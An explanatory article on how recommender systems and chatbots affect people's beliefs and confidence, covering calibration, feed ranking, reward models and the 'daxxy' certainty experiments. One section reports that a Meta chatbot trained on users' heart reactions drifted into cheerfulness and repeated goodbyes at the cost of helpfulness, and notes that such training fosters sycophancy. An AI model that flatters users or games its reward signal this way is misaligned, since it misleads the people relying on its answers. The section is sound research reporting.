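# How learning systems shape human beliefs and confidence through feedback and its absence

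## Belief, confidence and feedback

A learning system is software that changes its behaviour in response to data, including data about how its users react to it. Most people who go online meet two kinds, recommender systems and chatbots. A recommender system chooses and orders what a user sees, often without the user typing any request. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes their use in social media, news, streaming, shopping and advertising. A chatbot answers questions and holds conversations using a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. Its developers have tuned the model on people's judgements of its answers. Companies train both kinds on what people do, and people pick up beliefs from what the systems show and tell them.

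Some researchers who study this exchange measure whether people changed their minds, some whether they became more confident, and some whether they were more often right afterwards. A finding about one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the other two.

Take a woman who learns birdsong on walks with a friend. In May she names 100 songs, gets 66 right and feels, on average, 66% sure of her answers. She walks all summer. Her friend knows less about birds than she does and nods at every name, and the birds mostly stay hidden in the leaves. In August she names 100 songs, gets 66 right again, and now feels 75% sure on average. A belief is what a person takes to be true, which researchers read off from answers, ratings or choices, and hers may be exactly what they were in May. Her accuracy, the share of answers that are right, has not moved. Only her confidence has risen, meaning how sure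 she feels that her answers are right. (Psychologists often call it certainty.)

*Learning with certainty in childhood* (Baer and Kidd, 2022) reviews evidence that people and other animals look for more information when they are unsure and turn their attention elsewhere when they are sure. A run of lucky guesses could therefore make a learner so confident that she stops collecting the evidence that would have corrected her. Strong confidence also makes people slow to revise a belief when someone confidently contradicts them, though Baer and Kidd note that this protects people who judge their own knowledge well from others' overconfident claims.

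### Measuring confidence against accuracy

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated person gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. To check this, researchers sort answers by stated confidence and count the right ones in each band. Here are the birdwatcher's 100 answers from August:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right | Sum of squared errors |
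|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points | 9.60 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | +10 points | 6.60 |
| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% | +20 points | 7.50 |
| All (average 75%) | 100 | 66 | 66% | +9 points | 23.70 |

The confidence gap is average confidence minus the share of answers that are right, here 75% minus 66%, or 9 percentage points. A positive gap means overconfidence. She is well calibrated in the bands where she feels only fairly sure, so her gap comes from the higher bands, where her "90%" answers are right no more often than her "80%" ones.

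The Brier score is calculated from each answer separately. In its modern form, as defined in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, it is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which here is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the 90% band, the difference is 0.1 for each of her 21 right answers, which squares to 0.01, and 0.9 for each of her 9 wrong answers, which squares to 0.81. The squares for that band add up to 7.50. Adding the totals for all three bands and dividing by 100 gives a score of 0.237.

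A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who says "50%" to everything scores 0.25. The birdwatcher would have scored 0.224 if she had said "66%" every time, so varying her confidence made her score worse.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score for weather forecasts. Under the scoring systems of the time, forecasters could improve their scores by stating something other than what they expected. Brier's score removes that incentive. If the true chance of rain is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score in its modern form is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score. Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double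 the modern ones. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said "30%" each time would have scored 0.42.

The confidence gap and the Brier score can each mislead when used alone. A person might say "50%" for half of her answers and "90%" for the other half, and be right on 70% of each half. Her confidence gap is zero, but she is underconfident in the first half and overconfident in the second. The Brier score depends on both calibration and knowledge, so it can improve because someone learned more about birds, even if she is still just as overconfident. Good calibration is also a modest achievement, since the birdwatcher would have been perfectly calibrated if she had said "66%" for every answer, which would not have helped anyone tell which answers to trust. Baer and Kidd define calibration more strictly, as high certainty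 whenever the answer is right and low certainty whenever it is wrong.

### How a recommender learns from its users

A recommender system and its users learn from each other. The system learns from behaviour such as clicks, ratings and viewing time. Users learn from what the system shows and what it leaves out. For example, someone who never sees a rumour questioned in their feed may conclude that nobody doubts it. A feedback loop forms when a system's output changes people's behaviour and that behaviour becomes the system's next training data. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model such a loop mathematically in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*. In their model, users' opinions drift towards the recommended content, and they show that users can limit this drift by consuming less.

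A feedback loop can form without anyone changing their mind. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a shop whose software promotes one item. The promotion increases sales, the software treats those sales as a sign of quality, and it promotes the item more. Finding a loop in a system's data therefore does not by itself show that anyone's beliefs have changed.

The social network X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which makes it the easiest large recommender to describe. In outline, it works like this:

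1. The software gathers candidates. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the number at about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. It removes posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that come from accounts the user has blocked.
3. A model trained on past behaviour predicts, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to react in various ways. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code lists fifteen reactions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, and blocking or reporting its author.
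4. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights.
5. It adjusts the order, for instance by marking down repeated posts from one author, and mixes in advertisements.

The ranking of posts depends a good deal on the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists three weights from the 2023 version: 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose the model gives a pleasant photograph a 30% chance of a like, 3% of a repost and 1% of a reply. Its score is 0.15 + 0.03 + 0.135, or 0.315. A provocative remark with a 5% chance of a like, 1% of a repost and 3% of a reply scores 0.44 and ranks above the photograph. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5. With the other two weights unchanged, the photograph would score 0.23 and the remark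 0.185, so the order would reverse without any change in users' tastes or in the truth of either post.

The ranking system takes little account of whether posts are true. Li and Gao simulated the system and tried a rule that held back posts with few predicted replies and quotations. The rule reduced the exposure of posts linking to unreliable sources, but it did not reduce the exposure of posts with misleading claims any more than that of other posts. Li and Gao's explanation is that predictions of engagement (measured use, such as clicks, replies and viewing time) carry little information about whether a claim is true.

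This account has gaps that outsiders cannot fill. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 version of the code depends on a model, list or setting that X did not release. Other platforms differ in their details and have changed their targets over time. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube changed its target from click rate to viewing time around 2011–2012. *Recommended Selves* (2026) quotes the judgement that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement".

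### How people's ratings shape a chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to train a chatbot from human feedback in three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. Next they show people two or more answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores answers. The usual formula depends only on the difference between two scores. If the scores are equal, it predicts that people will prefer each answer half the time. If one score is higher by 1, it predicts that people will prefer that answer about 73% of the time. In the last step, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer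 more likely.

The reward model thus stands in for a person's preference, which is a comparison between answers. Lambert points out that the answer people choose is often not correct but only better than the others, and all of them may be wrong. Developers now also train chatbots on answers that a program can check, as in much of mathematics, but no such check exists for advice about a quarrel with a sister.

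Some companies also train chatbots on the reactions of ordinary users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's message. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three chatbots with no weight, a small weight or a larger weight on that model, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the three chatbots. Compared with the no-weight version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and 28% with the larger one.

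The chatbot also became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily tuned version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. That version's helpfulness scores fell by 16%. The reward model predicted hearts well, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Training of this kind can also encourage sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user more than the facts warrant.

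### Outcomes, approval and reactions

"Feedback" has covered several things so far, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Outcome feedback is information about whether a judgement turned out right. A birdwatcher who has identified a hidden bird gets it when the bird hops into view. A chatbot's developers get it when a program checks the chatbot's arithmetic. Without it, nothing in the situation corrects mistakes, and practice can raise confidence without raising accuracy. Often feedback is only partly missing, for reasons connected with the judgement itself. This is called selective feedback. For example, an employer sees how the people she hired turned out but never learns how those she rejected would have done.

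Approval is another party's agreement or praise, like the friend's nod. The nod would be evidence that the person is right if the friend knew birds and would point out a mistake, but neither is true of this friend. Without approval, the person may interpret silence as doubt or as consent. Either interpretation can change how sure she feels, even though she has learned nothing new about the bird.

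The software records a user's clicks, hearts and seconds of viewing as data for the system, but these reactions need not express approval. Stanford researchers surveyed 715 users of X about their values and compared the answers with the users' feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that people were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with, so a system trained on engagement responds to an angry reply by showing more posts like the one that provoked it. The system can also make the opposite error, treating a skipped song as disliked when the listener might like it on another day.

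Missing reactions are difficult to handle because a learning system usually has to count them as something. Users gave a heart to about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages, and Han and colleagues labelled every message without one as a negative example, whether the user disliked it, had no strong feeling or did not know the button existed. A recommender has no reactions to learn from for posts it never showed.

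A like can be more than one kind of feedback. When a user posts a claim and fifty people like it, the likes are approval to her and training data to the platform. They are not outcome feedback, because nobody learns from them whether the claim is true, but she may well feel more confident in it after receiving them.

### Why studies assign people at random

Suppose a survey finds that heavy chatbot users are surer of their opinions than people who never use chatbots. The chatbots may have made them surer, but confident people may also enjoy chatbots more, or age or schooling may explain both the chatbot use and the confidence. Researchers can address these other explanations by randomly assigning who gets the chatbot. The groups then differ at the outset only by chance, and chance differences matter less in larger groups.

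A study needs a control group even if it measures the same people before and after the treatment. Someone who answers a question twice may feel surer the second time only because she has answered it before or read the news in between. A control group of randomly chosen people who also answer twice, but don't get the treatment, shows how much would have changed anyway.

The test at Meta randomly assigned users to differently tuned chatbots, with at least a million user messages in each group, so it can show that one way of tuning draws more hearts than another. It had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show what using one does to a person, and it did not measure beliefs or confidence. Han and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% rise in hearts runs from under 1% to nearly 19%. They calculated it as if every message were independent, but they randomized users rather than messages,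 and each user may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

If the control group does nothing while the other group talks to a chatbot about vaccines, researchers cannot tell how much of any difference between the groups comes from the conversation itself and how much from the facts in it. They can separate the two effects by giving the control group the same facts on a plain page.

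## An experiment on what makes learners feel certain

The birdwatcher's confidence rose over the summer while her accuracy stayed the same, so something else must have raised it, perhaps her friend's nods. In *Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning*, Martí, Mollica and colleagues (2018) studied what people's certainty depends on as they work out a rule from examples. They tested whether certainty was better predicted by the strength of the evidence learners had seen or by their record of right and wrong answers. The record predicted it better, though the evidence counted too. Celeste Kidd, one of the four researchers, drew on the work in a 2019 address to AI researchers.

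### Guessing what "daxxy" means

The researchers recruited 552 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to work out the meaning of an invented word, "daxxy". On each of 24 trials, participants saw one shape and guessed whether it was a daxxy. They learned whether the guess was right and answered yes or no when asked if they were certain what the word meant.

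There were only eight shapes, one for each combination of two colours, two sizes and two forms, and each participant saw every shape three times. For each participant, one of ten hidden rules determined which shapes were daxxies. The simplest rule was "red". One of the harder rules appears in the paper as a list of four shapes, but it amounts to "at least two of green, large and triangular".

| Shape | Daxxy under the easy rule? | Daxxy under the harder rule? |
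|---|---|---|
| Large green triangle | no | yes |
| Large green square | no | yes |
| Small green triangle | no | yes |
| Small green square | no | no |
| Large red triangle | yes | yes |
| Large red square | yes | no |
| Small red triangle | yes | no |
| Small red square | yes | no |

Under the harder rule, a participant who thinks that "daxxy" means "green" will be right about six of the eight shapes, all except the small green square and the large red triangle.

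### The ideal learner

To estimate how certain participants should have been, the researchers wrote a program that learns from the same examples by Bayes' rule. It considers rules built from the words for the six features and logical connectives. Each rule starts with a probability, and shorter rules start with higher ones. Each labelled shape then raises the probability of the rules that fit it and lowers the probability of the rest:

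P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

Entropy measures how widely the program spreads its probability across the possible rules. If the rules have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. If the program considers only "red", "large" and "square" and finds them equally likely, its entropy is 1.58 bits. It is then told that a large red triangle is a daxxy, which rules out "square" and leaves 1 bit. Next it is told that a small red triangle is also a daxxy, which rules out "large". Only "red" remains, so the entropy is 0. The real program considers far more rules and allows for some noise in the labels, so its entropy falls more slowly.

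The researchers also calculated domain entropy, which measures uncertainty about which shapes are daxxies. The program treats "red" and "red and large, or red and small" as different rules, although they pick out the same four shapes. If it split its probability evenly between them, it would have 1 bit of entropy over rules and no domain entropy. A person who can sort every shape correctly has good reason to say she knows what the word means, so domain entropy is the fairer benchmark for her certainty.

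The program is "ideal" only in a limited sense. The researchers chose its settings for noise and forgetting to match participants' accuracy, as Martí explains in his doctoral thesis, *Certainty and the Source of Misinformed Beliefs* (2021).

### What predicted certainty

The program predicted learning fairly well, accounting for half of the variation in participants' accuracy. The researchers then tested 38 possible predictors of certainty, one at a time. The best predictor was the share of right answers over the previous five trials, which accounted for 58% of the variation in certainty. Entropy over rules predicted certainty poorly.

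The researchers calculated the 58% from averages across participants for each rule and trial, which hide the differences between people. Domain entropy did even better on that measure, but recent accuracy ranked first on the Akaike information criterion, a score for statistical models that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The models ranked this way accounted for differences in how readily people call themselves certain and in how hard the rules are.

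Martí and colleagues also put six predictors into one regression. Each weight is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in that predictor while the other five stay the same. The last column shows this effect as a change in the odds that a participant says she is certain.

| Predictor | Weight | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Share right over the last five trials | +0.69 | 2.0 |
| Number of trials so far (logarithm) | −0.60 | 0.55 |
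| Total right so far | +0.54 | 1.7 |
| Domain entropy | −0.34 | 0.71 |
| Entropy over rules | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Fit of the best rule (logarithm) | −0.04 | 0.96 |

The last two weights are too small to distinguish from zero. The weight on the number of trials is negative, even though certainty generally rose during the experiment, because when two people have the same number of right answers, the one who has done more trials has made more mistakes. Domain entropy has about half the weight of recent accuracy, so participants' certainty followed the evidence to some extent.

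Certainty reached high levels only for rules that participants had learned to apply accurately. For some rules, it rose slowly even though accuracy never exceeded 50%, the level expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that this may be overconfidence. The experiment can't show the size of any gap between confidence and accuracy, because participants only answered yes or no when asked if they were certain, and a "yes" could mean 70% or 99% sure.

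Whether participants got the current trial right was a very poor predictor of their certainty. The paper's main text places the certainty question after the feedback, but the appendix to the thesis places the feedback at the end of the trial. If the appendix is right, participants answered the certainty question before learning whether their latest guess was correct, which may explain the result.

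Two variations gave a similar ranking, with recent accuracy predicting certainty somewhat better than the ideal learner's domain entropy did. In Experiment 3, another 536 people answered "Are you certain you're right?" after each guess. Accuracy over the last five trials and the current one accounted for 70% of the variation in their certainty, and domain entropy for 61%. In Experiment 4, 535 people rated their certainty about the word's meaning from one to five, and the figures were 77% and 69%.

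### Nineteen wrong answers and five right ones

ZME Science quotes Martí as saying that people "could get the first 19 guesses in a row wrong" and still feel very confident if they got the last five right. This is a useful illustration of the finding, although someone guessing at random would get 19 in a row wrong only about once in half a million attempts.

Suppose that the harder rule in the table applies. Nadia is wrong 19 times, decides that daxxies are green, and gets the last five right. This can happen if neither of the two awkward shapes appears in those five trials, which has a probability of 3 in 28, or about 11%, when the order is random. Her recent accuracy is 100%, her total is 5 out of 24, and her belief about the word is false. She has also had the evidence against it. She has seen the small green square three times, and each time the feedback told her that it was not a daxxy.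 (With only two possible answers, "wrong" reveals the right one.)

Omar sees the same shapes in the same order but gets the first 19 right and the last five wrong. The program's entropy depends only on the labelled shapes, so it is the same for both learners. Assume, for illustration, that one standard deviation is 25 percentage points of recent accuracy and five answers in the total. Nadia is then 4 standard deviations ahead on recent accuracy and 2.8 behind on total accuracy. In the regression, her log odds of saying "certain" are higher than his by 4 × 0.69 − 2.8 × 0.54, or about 1.25, which makes her odds about 3.5 times his.

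Nadia has some reason to discount her 19 mistakes, because they came from ideas she has since given up and not from the rule "green". Martí and colleagues suggest that learners keep only one rule in mind at a time. Such a learner would naturally test her rule against the answers she has received since she last changed her mind. But five trials are a weak test. To find the flaw in "green", Nadia would have to remember the earlier shapes and check her new rule against them.

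### Taking the feedback away

Participants in the first experiment may have relied on feedback only because it was available. Experiment 2 tested whether people without feedback would rely on something closer to the ideal learner's measures. Another 577 people saw all eight shapes on one screen, each with its correct label. They said whether they were certain what the word meant, then labelled the same eight shapes themselves. They received no feedback on their answers. The number of shapes they labelled correctly was the best predictor of their certainty, ahead of domain entropy and the program's other measures.

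This result is hard to interpret. Participants stated their certainty before they took the test, so they could not have based it on their scores. Their certainty and their scores probably both depended on how well they had grasped the rule. Everyone with the same rule had also seen the same evidence, so the program's measures could hardly explain why one of them felt certain and another did not. The program also did not predict accuracy in this experiment, and Martí calls doing so "an essential prerequisite" for using it to test certainty.

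The task in Experiment 2 was also different. Participants saw all the evidence at once, had little to remember, and did well, averaging 62% to 95% accuracy depending on the rule. Without feedback, the ideal learner's measures still were not the best predictors of certainty. But the experiment does not show whether missing feedback makes people more confident, less confident or worse calibrated, because no comparable group did the same task with feedback.

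To isolate the effect of feedback, Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, had 29 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots. Each block of trials mixed two tasks, each either easy or difficult and with or without feedback. Feedback made no difference to accuracy, which averaged 85% on easy tasks and 67% on difficult ones. But people rated their performance lower on tasks without feedback, and chose those tasks less often when a bonus depended on how well they had done. When only the difficult task had feedback, they chose it more often than the easy one.

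These people became less confident in their ability when they got no feedback. The birdwatcher became more confident, but unlike them, she had an approving friend. They did still have their own impression of each answer. In a later experiment with 46 new participants, Rouault and colleagues asked for a confidence rating after every answer that received no feedback. The ratings were higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and they helped predict which task people would later choose, even after accounting for accuracy and speed.

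### Doubts about cause

The title of the 2018 paper states that past performance *determines* certainty, but the study's design cannot establish this. The researchers assigned people to rules, but they did not assign anyone to a run of successes. As people learn, their recent accuracy and total number of correct answers rise while the program's entropy falls, so a regression has difficulty separating these predictors. Martí and colleagues acknowledge that the weights depended moderately on which predictors they included. They also point out that people who pay close attention will score better, and that scores can reflect this attention while the program's measures cannot. Attention might therefore produce both the good record and the certainty.

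Other work makes a direct effect of feedback more plausible. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill* (2025), people had to infer a hidden state of the task they were doing. They were more confident in their inference after positive feedback, whether or not the inference was correct.

The ideal learner may also poorly describe how people learn rules. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) tested a program that combines Bayesian inference with a neural network. The program predicted people's answers in a similar task better than 21 Bayesian programs that reason only with explicit rules. A model that better describes what people infer might also better predict how certain they feel. If so, the 2018 study underrated the role of evidence.

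Daxxies also differ from beliefs that matter to people. Participants had no prior opinion about daxxies, no friends who held the opposite view, and nothing to lose by being wrong. Martí's thesis links the experiments to beliefs as serious as that the Earth is flat. It also reports a survey about 30 misinformed beliefs, of which the median participant held nine. The survey shows how common such beliefs are, but it cannot show that recent feedback made anyone sure of them.

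### Where confidence follows the evidence

Studies of perception had produced different results. In 2016, Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs, in *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, had five people make more than 22,000 judgements about which ear was receiving faster clicks. As the evidence got stronger, people's confidence rose in the judgements they got right and fell in the ones they got wrong. A statistical model of confidence predicts this pattern, because someone who errs when the evidence is strong has usually had only a faint misleading impression. The pattern also appeared when 27 other people, without any feedback, judged which of two countries had more inhabitants.

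The country task tested general knowledge, so the contrast cannot simply be between perception and thought. Martí and colleagues suggested that it comes from learning, since only the daxxy task required people to combine evidence from many trials. An earlier experiment counts against this explanation. Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene (2015), in *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning*, presented 18 people with long sequences of two sights or two sounds. The chance that one would follow the other sometimes changed without warning. Participants had to learn these probabilities across many trials, and their confidence in their estimates rose and fell with that of an ideal observer.

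People may also differ in what makes them feel certain. Stojic, Eldar and colleagues (2018), in *Are you sure about that?*, asked people to predict the value of cartoon beetles from four features, such as the size of their wings. Participants' confidence followed that of a Bayesian learner if they were good at telling when their own predictions were accurate, but not otherwise. Only 11 people rated their confidence, so this is weak evidence at best.

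Even for perception, the statistical account of confidence is disputed. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* (2018) found signs that people use rules of thumb, and argued that the experiment by Sanders and colleagues could not settle whether confidence is Bayesian. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* (2020) describes the results of earlier tests as mixed, and its own results went against the Bayesian hypothesis.

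A mixture of influences fits these findings better than either extreme. *Consistency within change* (2024) examined a widely used task in which people repeatedly predict the next outcome. People were more confident when they had succeeded on the previous trial and less confident when a Bayesian learner would have been uncertain. Both effects appeared in every run of the test. The 2018 regression has the same form, with a large weight on recent success and a smaller one on the state of the evidence.

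### The daxxy task with children

All known repetitions of the daxxy task involve members of the original team. In *Emergence of certainty representations for guiding concept learning*, Yang, Martí and colleagues (2024) gave a simpler version to children aged four to eight and analysed the results of 71 of them. This version had four shapes, five possible rules and 12 trials. After each guess, the children showed how sure they were by pointing to one of three pictures of a child. As with the adults, the children's recent accuracy predicted their certainty better than the ideal learner did.

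The researchers then divided the children by age and concluded that younger children's certainty follows the evidence, while older children's follows feedback. For the 36 older children, recent accuracy was clearly the better model, scoring 451 on the Akaike criterion, where lower is better, against 480 for the ideal learner's best measure. For the 35 younger children, the two were practically tied, at 527.8 for the ideal learner and 528.5 for recent accuracy. Statisticians usually treat a difference of less than 2 as too small to favour either model.

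It is also unclear how well the ideal learner described the children's learning. For this, Yang and colleagues report the same coefficient and test statistic as in the adult study, to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The younger children may have followed the evidence more closely than adults do, or their answers may have been too erratic for either predictor to fit them well.

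## How confidence fares when outcomes are reported and when they are not

In most of the daxxy experiments, participants learned after each guess whether they were right. Few jobs provide feedback after every judgment. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain soon knows whether it rained, but a doctor who sends a coughing patient home may never learn what caused the cough. Researchers have measured calibration in both professions.

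### Forecasters and physicians

The US National Weather Service has issued rain probabilities nationwide since 1965. In *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Winkler and Murphy (1975) had 14 of its forecasters in St. Louis make 771 sets of forecasts over one winter, each for a twelve-hour period. On average, the forecasters gave a 22.9% chance of rain at a typical point in the area, and rain fell at the typical gauge in 22.7% of the periods. When Winkler and Murphy sorted the forecasts by stated probability, they found that rain was slightly rarer than stated after low forecasts and slightly more common after high ones, so the forecasters were slightly underconfident.

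Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted in 2009) found that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated their patients' chances of having pneumonia. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) reports that nine physicians made over 1,500 diagnoses and were right only about 20% of the time when they were 80% sure. Dawson's *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments* (1995) also gives 20% but puts the physicians' estimate at 90%. Although the estimates were far too high, they did reflect how well different symptoms predict pneumonia.

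The Behavioural Insights Team compares them with US weather forecasters. When these forecasters gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained 80% of the time. The team attributes the difference between the groups to feedback, but the comparison can't establish this because the groups also differ in many other ways.

Pneumonia is rare among patients with a cough. *Predicting Pneumonia in Adults with Respiratory Illness* cites a study by Diehr and colleagues of 1,819 patients with an acute cough at a US Army medical centre, 2.6% of whom had pneumonia. Suppose that 80% of patients with pneumonia have a certain sign, and so do 10% of the others. Among 1,000 coughing patients, about 21 of the 26 with pneumonia would have the sign, as would about 97 of the 974 without pneumonia. A patient with the sign would therefore have only an 18% chance of pneumonia. The rarity of pneumonia makes the physicians' task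 hard, but it may not explain their errors, since Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead judged that the physicians used base-rate information correctly.

Missing a case of pneumonia also does more harm than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, and Dawson describes how the prospect of regret can inflate a doctor's estimate. An estimate of 90% may partly reflect the doctor's concern about missing the case.

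Forecasters also have more practice with numbers and more help. They state probabilities in their daily work, and meteorologists widely use the Brier score to grade those forecasts. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes the computer-generated guidance that some forecasters had. Doctors can also be well calibrated. Dawson cites a study of emergency-room physicians whose estimates of the chance of a heart attack were generally accurate, although they were too high in the middle range, between 30% and 70%.

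The St. Louis experiment allows a better comparison because the people and their tools stayed the same. The forecasters also estimated the chance of rain *somewhere* in the area. The Weather Service normally checks its forecasts against a single official gauge, so they usually learned whether it had rained there but not whether it had rained elsewhere in the area. Their estimates averaged 24.0%, but rain fell on at least one of the 20 gauges in 33.2% of the periods.

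Missing feedback may explain that error, but so may confusion about an unfamiliar question. In 59 of the 771 sets, the forecasters gave the whole area a lower chance of rain than one of the points inside it, which is logically impossible. Either way, being well calibrated about one gauge did not make them so about the area around it.

### Hits that an employer sees and misses that she does not

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth published the classic account of selective feedback, *Confidence in Judgment*, in 1978. They wanted to explain why people stay confident in poor judgement despite long experience. They argued that a judgement often leads to an action, and the action determines which outcomes people see. An employer sees only the people she hired, and takes the share who succeed as a measure of her judgement. But that share also depends on how many applicants would have succeeded anyway,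 how few she hires, and what happens to them once they have the job.

Take an invented employer with 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would succeed if hired. She hires 200.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Rejected | 370 | 430 | 800 |
| All applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

She sees only the top row, the applicants she hired, 65% of whom succeed. But she judged only 56% of all applicants correctly, or 560 out of 1,000, counting the 130 good hires and the 430 rejected applicants who would have failed. She has some skill, since hiring at random would have given her 100 good hires instead of 130.

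If the employer feels 65% sure of every decision, she is perfectly calibrated about the people she hired but overconfident by 11 points about those she rejected, because only 54% of her rejections were right. Experience can correct her confidence only about hires, since she never learns how the people she rejected would have done.

Now suppose that she gives her new staff good training and a patient supervisor, and 160 of the 200 succeed. Her visible success rate rises to 80%, although she chose the same people. The support prevented 30 of the 70 failures that would have occurred, or three in seven. An employer who used no judgement and hired by lottery, but gave the same support, would see about 143 successes, or 71%, which is a higher rate than hers before she offered support.

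Her rejections may even have become less accurate. If the support would have rescued the same proportion of the rejected applicants, another 184 of them would have succeeded, and only 31% of her rejections would have been right. Better support would then lead her to reject more people who would have done well, while seeming to give her more reason to trust her judgment of applicants.

Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981), in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, found that physicians relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order them for every patient who had it. The physicians gave most weight to the signs that went with pneumonia among the patients they had X-rayed. Those signs predicted pneumonia less accurately than the signs that went with it among all patients. Such a habit could sustain itself. For example, a doctor who believes that pneumonia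 always brings a fever will X-ray only feverish patients, so every case she finds will have a fever and she will miss the cases that don't.

Selective feedback, however, does not easily explain the physicians' large confidence gap. Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, found that doctors were more likely to order an X-ray when they thought pneumonia more likely. They therefore got the most feedback on the patients they gave the highest estimates, and those were the estimates on which they were most overconfident. This also counts against the Behavioural Insights Team's explanation that doctors learn the outcome too slowly.

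The doctors may have learned the outcomes without tallying them. A single clear X-ray doesn't contradict an estimate of 90%, because one in ten such patients should have a clear X-ray. A doctor would have to write down her estimates and later count the results to discover that only two in ten of her "90%" patients have pneumonia.

### Training people with a tally

In the first experiment of *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked participants to answer general-knowledge questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. Participants completed 11 sessions of 200 judgements each and received detailed feedback on their calibration after every session. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff describe the learning as considerable, but almost all of it followed the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same pattern.

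The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, possibly because participants learned a simple correction, such as lowering their high confidence ratings. Such a correction can improve a score without any new knowledge of the subject. The birdwatcher was right on 70% of the answers that she called 80% or 90% certain. If she had said 70% for all of those and left the rest alone, her Brier score would have improved from 0.237 to 0.222.

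The same correction would make her underconfident in a wood with easier birds. If she is right there on 90% of the answers she would once have called "90%" sure, and she now says "70%", her confidence is 20 points too low. Something like this may have happened to intelligence analysts. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, Kelly and Mandel (2024) found that calibration training helped overconfident analysts but made underconfident ones more underconfident on some tasks.

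Other training has had larger or longer effects. The Behavioural Insights Team also reports on a forecasting tournament about world politics, in which Moore and colleagues (2017) found that an hour of training halved overconfidence and the effect lasted into the following year. This training taught habits of thought, such as starting from how often similar events have happened, so its success is not evidence for feedback itself. Participants also kept forecasting real events, which may have suited the training better than a quiz. *Calibration of Probabilities* (1981), an early review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, concluded that training improves calibration only to a limited extent.

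### Confidence as a substitute for feedback

A person who never learns any outcomes may be badly calibrated even if she reasons perfectly. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that someone whose probabilities are consistent with one another should always expect to be well calibrated if she knows the outcomes of all earlier events each time she makes a judgement. Without outcomes, she should expect it for a set of interchangeable events only if she regards them as independent.

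A person answering 100 questions from an old atlas might think there is a 70% chance that the atlas is reliable and, to keep things simple, that an unreliable one would be wrong about everything. She sensibly says "70%" each time and gets either all 100 right or none, so her calibration is poor either way. If she had learned the first outcome before giving her second answer, she would have known which atlas she had and said "100%" or "0%" from then on. Kadane and Lichtenstein still thought that the many findings of overconfidence were probably sound, but doubted that training people to be calibrated was worthwhile.

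Participants in Rouault and colleagues' dot-judging experiment became less confident without feedback. But people may still learn from their own sense of having been right.

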